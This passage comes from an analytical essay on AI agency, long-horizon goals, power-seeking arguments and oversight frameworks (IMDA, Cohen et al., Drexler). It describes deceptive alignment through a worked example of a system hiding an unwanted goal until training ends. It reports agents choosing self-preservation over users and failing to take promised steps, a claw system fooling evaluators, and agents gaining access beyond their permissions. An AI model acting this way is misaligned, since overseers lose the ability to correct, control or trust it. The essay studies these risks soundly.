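of cases. That is one case in 3 if it has a single choice to make, and one in 1,025 if it has ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. Roughly, if one action keeps more options open than another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states favour that action as favour the other.

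Planning far ahead could also make an unwanted goal harder to remove. Suppose a system has a goal that its trainers would penalise, acting on that goal is worth one unit a day to the system, and training will last another 30 days. If the system acts on the goal now, it gets one unit before its trainers change the goal. If it behaves well until training ends, it gets nothing for 30 days and one unit a day after that. A system that plans a week ahead should act now, but one that plans a year ahead should wait, since it can expect 335 units in that year. The trainers would then correct the short-sighted system but reward the far-sighted one, which would keep its unwanted goal.

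Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires long-term planning, and the system must also detect that it is in training and when training has ended. A system whose goals all concern the next step gains nothing by waiting for training to end, and it may not need a world model.

### Would an agent seek what is useful to it?

David Thorstad objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Supporting the worry about catastrophe would require showing that many agents would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that it takes substantial additional assumptions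 to get from "survival is useful" to a serious difficulty in shutting agents down.

This is a good reason not to infer an agent's behaviour from one goal alone. The conference agent might do better with a bigger budget, but if it also aims to stay within the limit its user set, it won't try to get one. However, the objection holds only if the agent's other goals are good enough to hold it back. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for ways to make money will probably find some that are honest by its standard but not by ours.

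Thorstad also challenges the counting argument. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rankings favour going there. If one objects that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether the agent would avoid being switched off. Developers also don't choose an agent's goals by shuffling rewards at random. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what trained agents will do, but Ngo and colleagues don't rely on it. They give separate reasons why training might produce troublesome goals.

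Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, €50,000 and introductions to fifty leading chemists help with different goals. The claim becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore of little use for predicting the behavior of an office assistant with a few permissions, and more useful for a future system that could realistically take control of a great deal.

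A goal can also be dangerous without being long or complex. In an example Russell imagines, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. The danger comes from the scale of the goal and its lack of limits. Adding "without harming anyone" would make the goal more complex but much safer. The example therefore supports worrying more about a goal's scope than about its complexity in general.

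### Evidence from tests

Thorstad asked GPT-4o about Russell's example, and it rejected the tumour plan on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that language models are less likely than simpler systems to misread their instructions so badly. But a model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it would do as an agent.

*SurvAIval* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests both what agents say and what they do. Agents with tools have to make decisions that affect themselves, such as whether to report their own errors, give up permissions or hand their work to a replacement. Across 15 models from six developers, agents put their own preservation ahead of the needs of the person they worked for in 26.4% of episodes. Sometimes they promised to take a step but didn't take it.

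Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models don't necessarily have higher rates. The rates also depended strongly on the pressures in the scenario and the type of decision. These results show that self-preservation is a practical problem, but not that longer goals cause it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help a system escape human control. One is agency, which they divide into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. They rated the evidence for both agency and self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in ordinary use,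 and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

More realistic tests can themselves be risky. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access acted against the interests of a real software project. In a closed simulation, the same actions could not have affected anyone outside the test.

### Checking a summary and checking a plan

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's concern about goal complexity doesn't assume that a system seeks power. They argue that the more complex a goal is, the harder it is to verify that an agent is pursuing it as people intended. Evaluators can test a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote, but they have no such reference for a long plan that adapts to circumstances and trades one value against another.

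Suppose the conference agent chooses a cheap venue outside the city and spends the savings on travel grants for students. To judge this decision, the organiser has to weigh convenience for some guests against the chance for others to come at all. The organiser won't see the result for months, and will never know how the conference would have gone at a more central venue. High attendance might be due to the grants, the speakers or the weather.

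For such goals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest scalable oversight, which organises evaluation in layers, and mechanistic interpretability, which is meant to make a model's internal reasoning visible. Layers of evaluation could help the organiser check whether the agent added up the costs correctly and contacted enough venues. But the organiser would still have to decide how much a student's attendance is worth compared with a professor's convenience, or accept the agent's judgment.

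Simple goals can be hard to verify too. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that was trained to grab a ball with a claw, using feedback from people on what they saw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Some long jobs are fairly easy to check, such as SWE-Clar's programming jobs, which have acceptance tests. Trade-offs, delayed results and a limited view of what happened seem to matter more for verification than length does. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks is therefore a poor measure of how hard an agent would be to supervise.

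### Bounded services

Some researchers question whether anyone needs to build general agents with long goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes a large collection of AI services instead, including services that develop new services. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he described current AI systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He expected that such systems would eventually be able to automate all human tasks piece by piece.

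The limits apply only to the task, so the system can still know a great deal. One of Drexler's examples is a translation service with superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, which it needs to translate difficult texts well. Each job ends when the service delivers the translation, so it has no long-term goal that more money or running for longer would help it achieve.

An organiser could run the conference this way, with one service listing suitable venues, another estimating their costs, and a third drafting invitations. The organiser would choose among the options and authorise each payment. Only the organiser would need to keep the six-month goal in mind, and each service's work would be easier to check than the whole plan.

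However, a system made of bounded services isn't necessarily bounded itself. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that Drexler's services can be very competent in combination, even though each has limited resources and a short-term goal. If one service writes a plan, another assigns the steps and a third checks progress, together they may pursue a long-term goal that none of them has individually. Drexler acknowledges that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

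His later essay *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, recommends limiting systems' authority and resources rather than their capability. He accepts the argument about convergent instrumental goals for systems that act on final goals, but points out that a system can reason about a goal without acting on it. He argues that training selects models for how well they perform tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival.

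The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system that can solve long tasks will tend to behave as if it wants something, though not necessarily what its developers trained it to pursue. One commenter objected that people can think of a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply was that such a person still wants to answer the question of how to do it. This seems compatible with Drexler's design, since wanting to answer a question is a bounded goal. Safety depends on whether the ability to plan also brings goals that continue after the question is answered, and the exchange doesn't settle that.

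### The cost of keeping people involved

Bounded services have to compete with agents that need less supervision. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because systems that carry out complex plans autonomously can replace human labour, which could make them enormously valuable. Suppose the conference involves 500 decisions and the organiser needs three minutes to approve each one. Approving them all takes 25 hours, but approving only the 20 most important takes one hour if the agent makes the rest itself.

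Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI. Quality matters more than speed in these decisions, he says, and a system that could make an excellent decision could equally well suggest it to a person. He accepts that speed may favour AI control of tactical decisions. His argument is convincing for a company deciding whether to enter a new market, but less so for hundreds of small choices about an event's hotels and catering, where the organiser's time may cost more than an occasional mistake.

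Dividing the work also has drawbacks. A service that writes the programme may need information about why a speaker declined, which rooms are noisy and what the organiser promised a sponsor. Someone has to pass this on, and people may prefer one agent that keeps track of it all. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* likewise concludes that advanced AI need not be agentic under Drexler's model, but that there may be pressures towards making it so.

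### Rules for long-term planners

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed regulating AI systems that plan over the long term. They define a long-term planning agent as a system designed to make plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They argue that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them.

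They propose a ban rather than safety tests, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may be dangerous. Ngo and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment gives this argument some support, as does the practical problem of testing agents on the open internet. But a ban would also prevent the use of long-term planners that are safe.

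Regulators would also need a way to tell how far ahead a system plans. METR's time horizon doesn't measure this, because an agent can finish a task that takes people many hours without considering what will happen tomorrow. Cohen and colleagues' definition is about how a system chooses between plans, which is closer to Ngo and colleagues' internal goals than to anything current benchmarks measure.

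### Oversight matched to the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want an agent's profile to guide its oversight, with each dimension informing a different decision. Regulators might require only periodic reviews for an agent with little autonomy, but continuous monitoring and a means of override for a highly autonomous one. Efficacy helps determine the level of risk. Goal complexity determines how to verify the agent's behaviour, and generality determines whether rules for one industry are enough. They recommend reassessing agents for each deployment, because giving the same model a new tool can change its profile.

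Official guidance has begun to make similar distinctions. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which offers guidance to organisations that want to use agents. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, describe it as apparently the only formal framework specifically for agentic AI. The May 2026 version treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be.

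Errors are more likely when a task is more complex. IMDA measures complexity by the number of steps and how much analysis each requires. Extracting action points from meeting minutes, for example, is simpler than applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests. More autonomy also makes errors more likely. The severity of an error depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of its permitted actions, and whether they are reversible.

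IMDA also considers the agent's surroundings, but mostly for security. An agent that reads only a trusted internal database is less exposed than one that browses the web, where a page may contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. This exposure to attack is different from how hard events are to predict or interpret. For example, a vague email from a hotel would make the conference agent's environment more open, but it wouldn't be an attack. IMDA gives no numerical scale for any of these factors, so two companies could grade the same agent differently.

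The World Economic Forum has also published recommendations. According to *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, both organisations want safeguards to scale with an agent's complexity, potential impact and autonomy. An agent's complexity isn't quite the same as its goal's complexity, since several interacting programs may do one simple job.

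One company in IMDA's guidance grades permissions and impact almost exclusively. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of request to its IT department by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, questions about the status of a request | Resolve them after the user confirms |
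| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos decides what the agent is allowed to do based on an action's consequences rather than the difficulty of the work. It lets the agent investigate a failed connection, which may take many steps, but not make a security change, which may take one command.

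Software engineers also use openness to decide whether to build an agent at all. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends agents only where simpler software isn't enough, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both advise reserving them for open-ended tasks. It also rules out agents if nobody can verify the outcome, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Open-ended tasks are often hard to verify, so these rules permit agents in fewer cases than they first seem to. The conference task is open-ended enough to justify an agent, but the power to sign contracts might rule one out.

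The approaches differ in what they grade:

| Approach | Goals | Environment | Permissions and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | How far ahead the agent plans | Not graded | Controls on the resources needed to build it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | Whether it is simulated, mediated or physical | Efficacy |
| IMDA | Steps and analysis in the task | Exposure to external systems | Access, range of actions, reversibility |
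| Dayos | Not graded | Not graded | Severity, reversibility, ease of review |
| *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* | Open-ended tasks favour an agent | Unstructured settings favour an agent | Irreversible or high-stakes actions rule one out |

### Simple systems with dangerous access

A system can be barely agentic and still very dangerous if it controls the wrong equipment. These examples separate the two:

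| System | Goal | Environment | What a serious error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with one rule for the chlorine in a city's water | Simple | A few sensor readings | Make thousands of people ill |
| Program that plays *StarCraft II* | Long | Unpredictable but simulated | Lose a game |
| Conference agent that can only draft emails | Long, with many parts | Open | Mislead the organiser |
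| Conference agent that can sign contracts and pay | Long, with many parts | Open | Lose the €80,000 budget |

The two conference agents have the same goal and deal with the same hotels, but one can do far more damage. The water controller would score almost zero for goal and environment complexity, but it is the most dangerous of the four.

A system that is less likely to fail can still be the bigger risk if its failures are more severe. Suppose the water controller has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an error that would cost €100 million, while the conference agent has a one in ten chance of an error that would cost €5,000. The agent is a thousand times as likely to fail, but its expected loss is €500, compared with €10,000 for the controller. A regulator who exempted simple systems would therefore overlook the controller, despite its higher expected loss.

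Restricting permissions is therefore often the easiest way to make an agent safer. An organiser can leave the conference agent's goal and web access unchanged and require approval only for contracts and payments. This prevents the most expensive mistakes while keeping most of the agent's usefulness.

This solution works only while the agent stays within its permissions. A simple controller won't try to obtain a password it lacks, and a mistaken conference agent may not either. But an agent with a broad goal could have a reason to acquire new access, and in an open environment it could find more ways to do so. A list of its current permissions would then underestimate the harm it could cause. Grading goals and environments is most useful for this kind of risk, where the agent's own actions can change what it can do.
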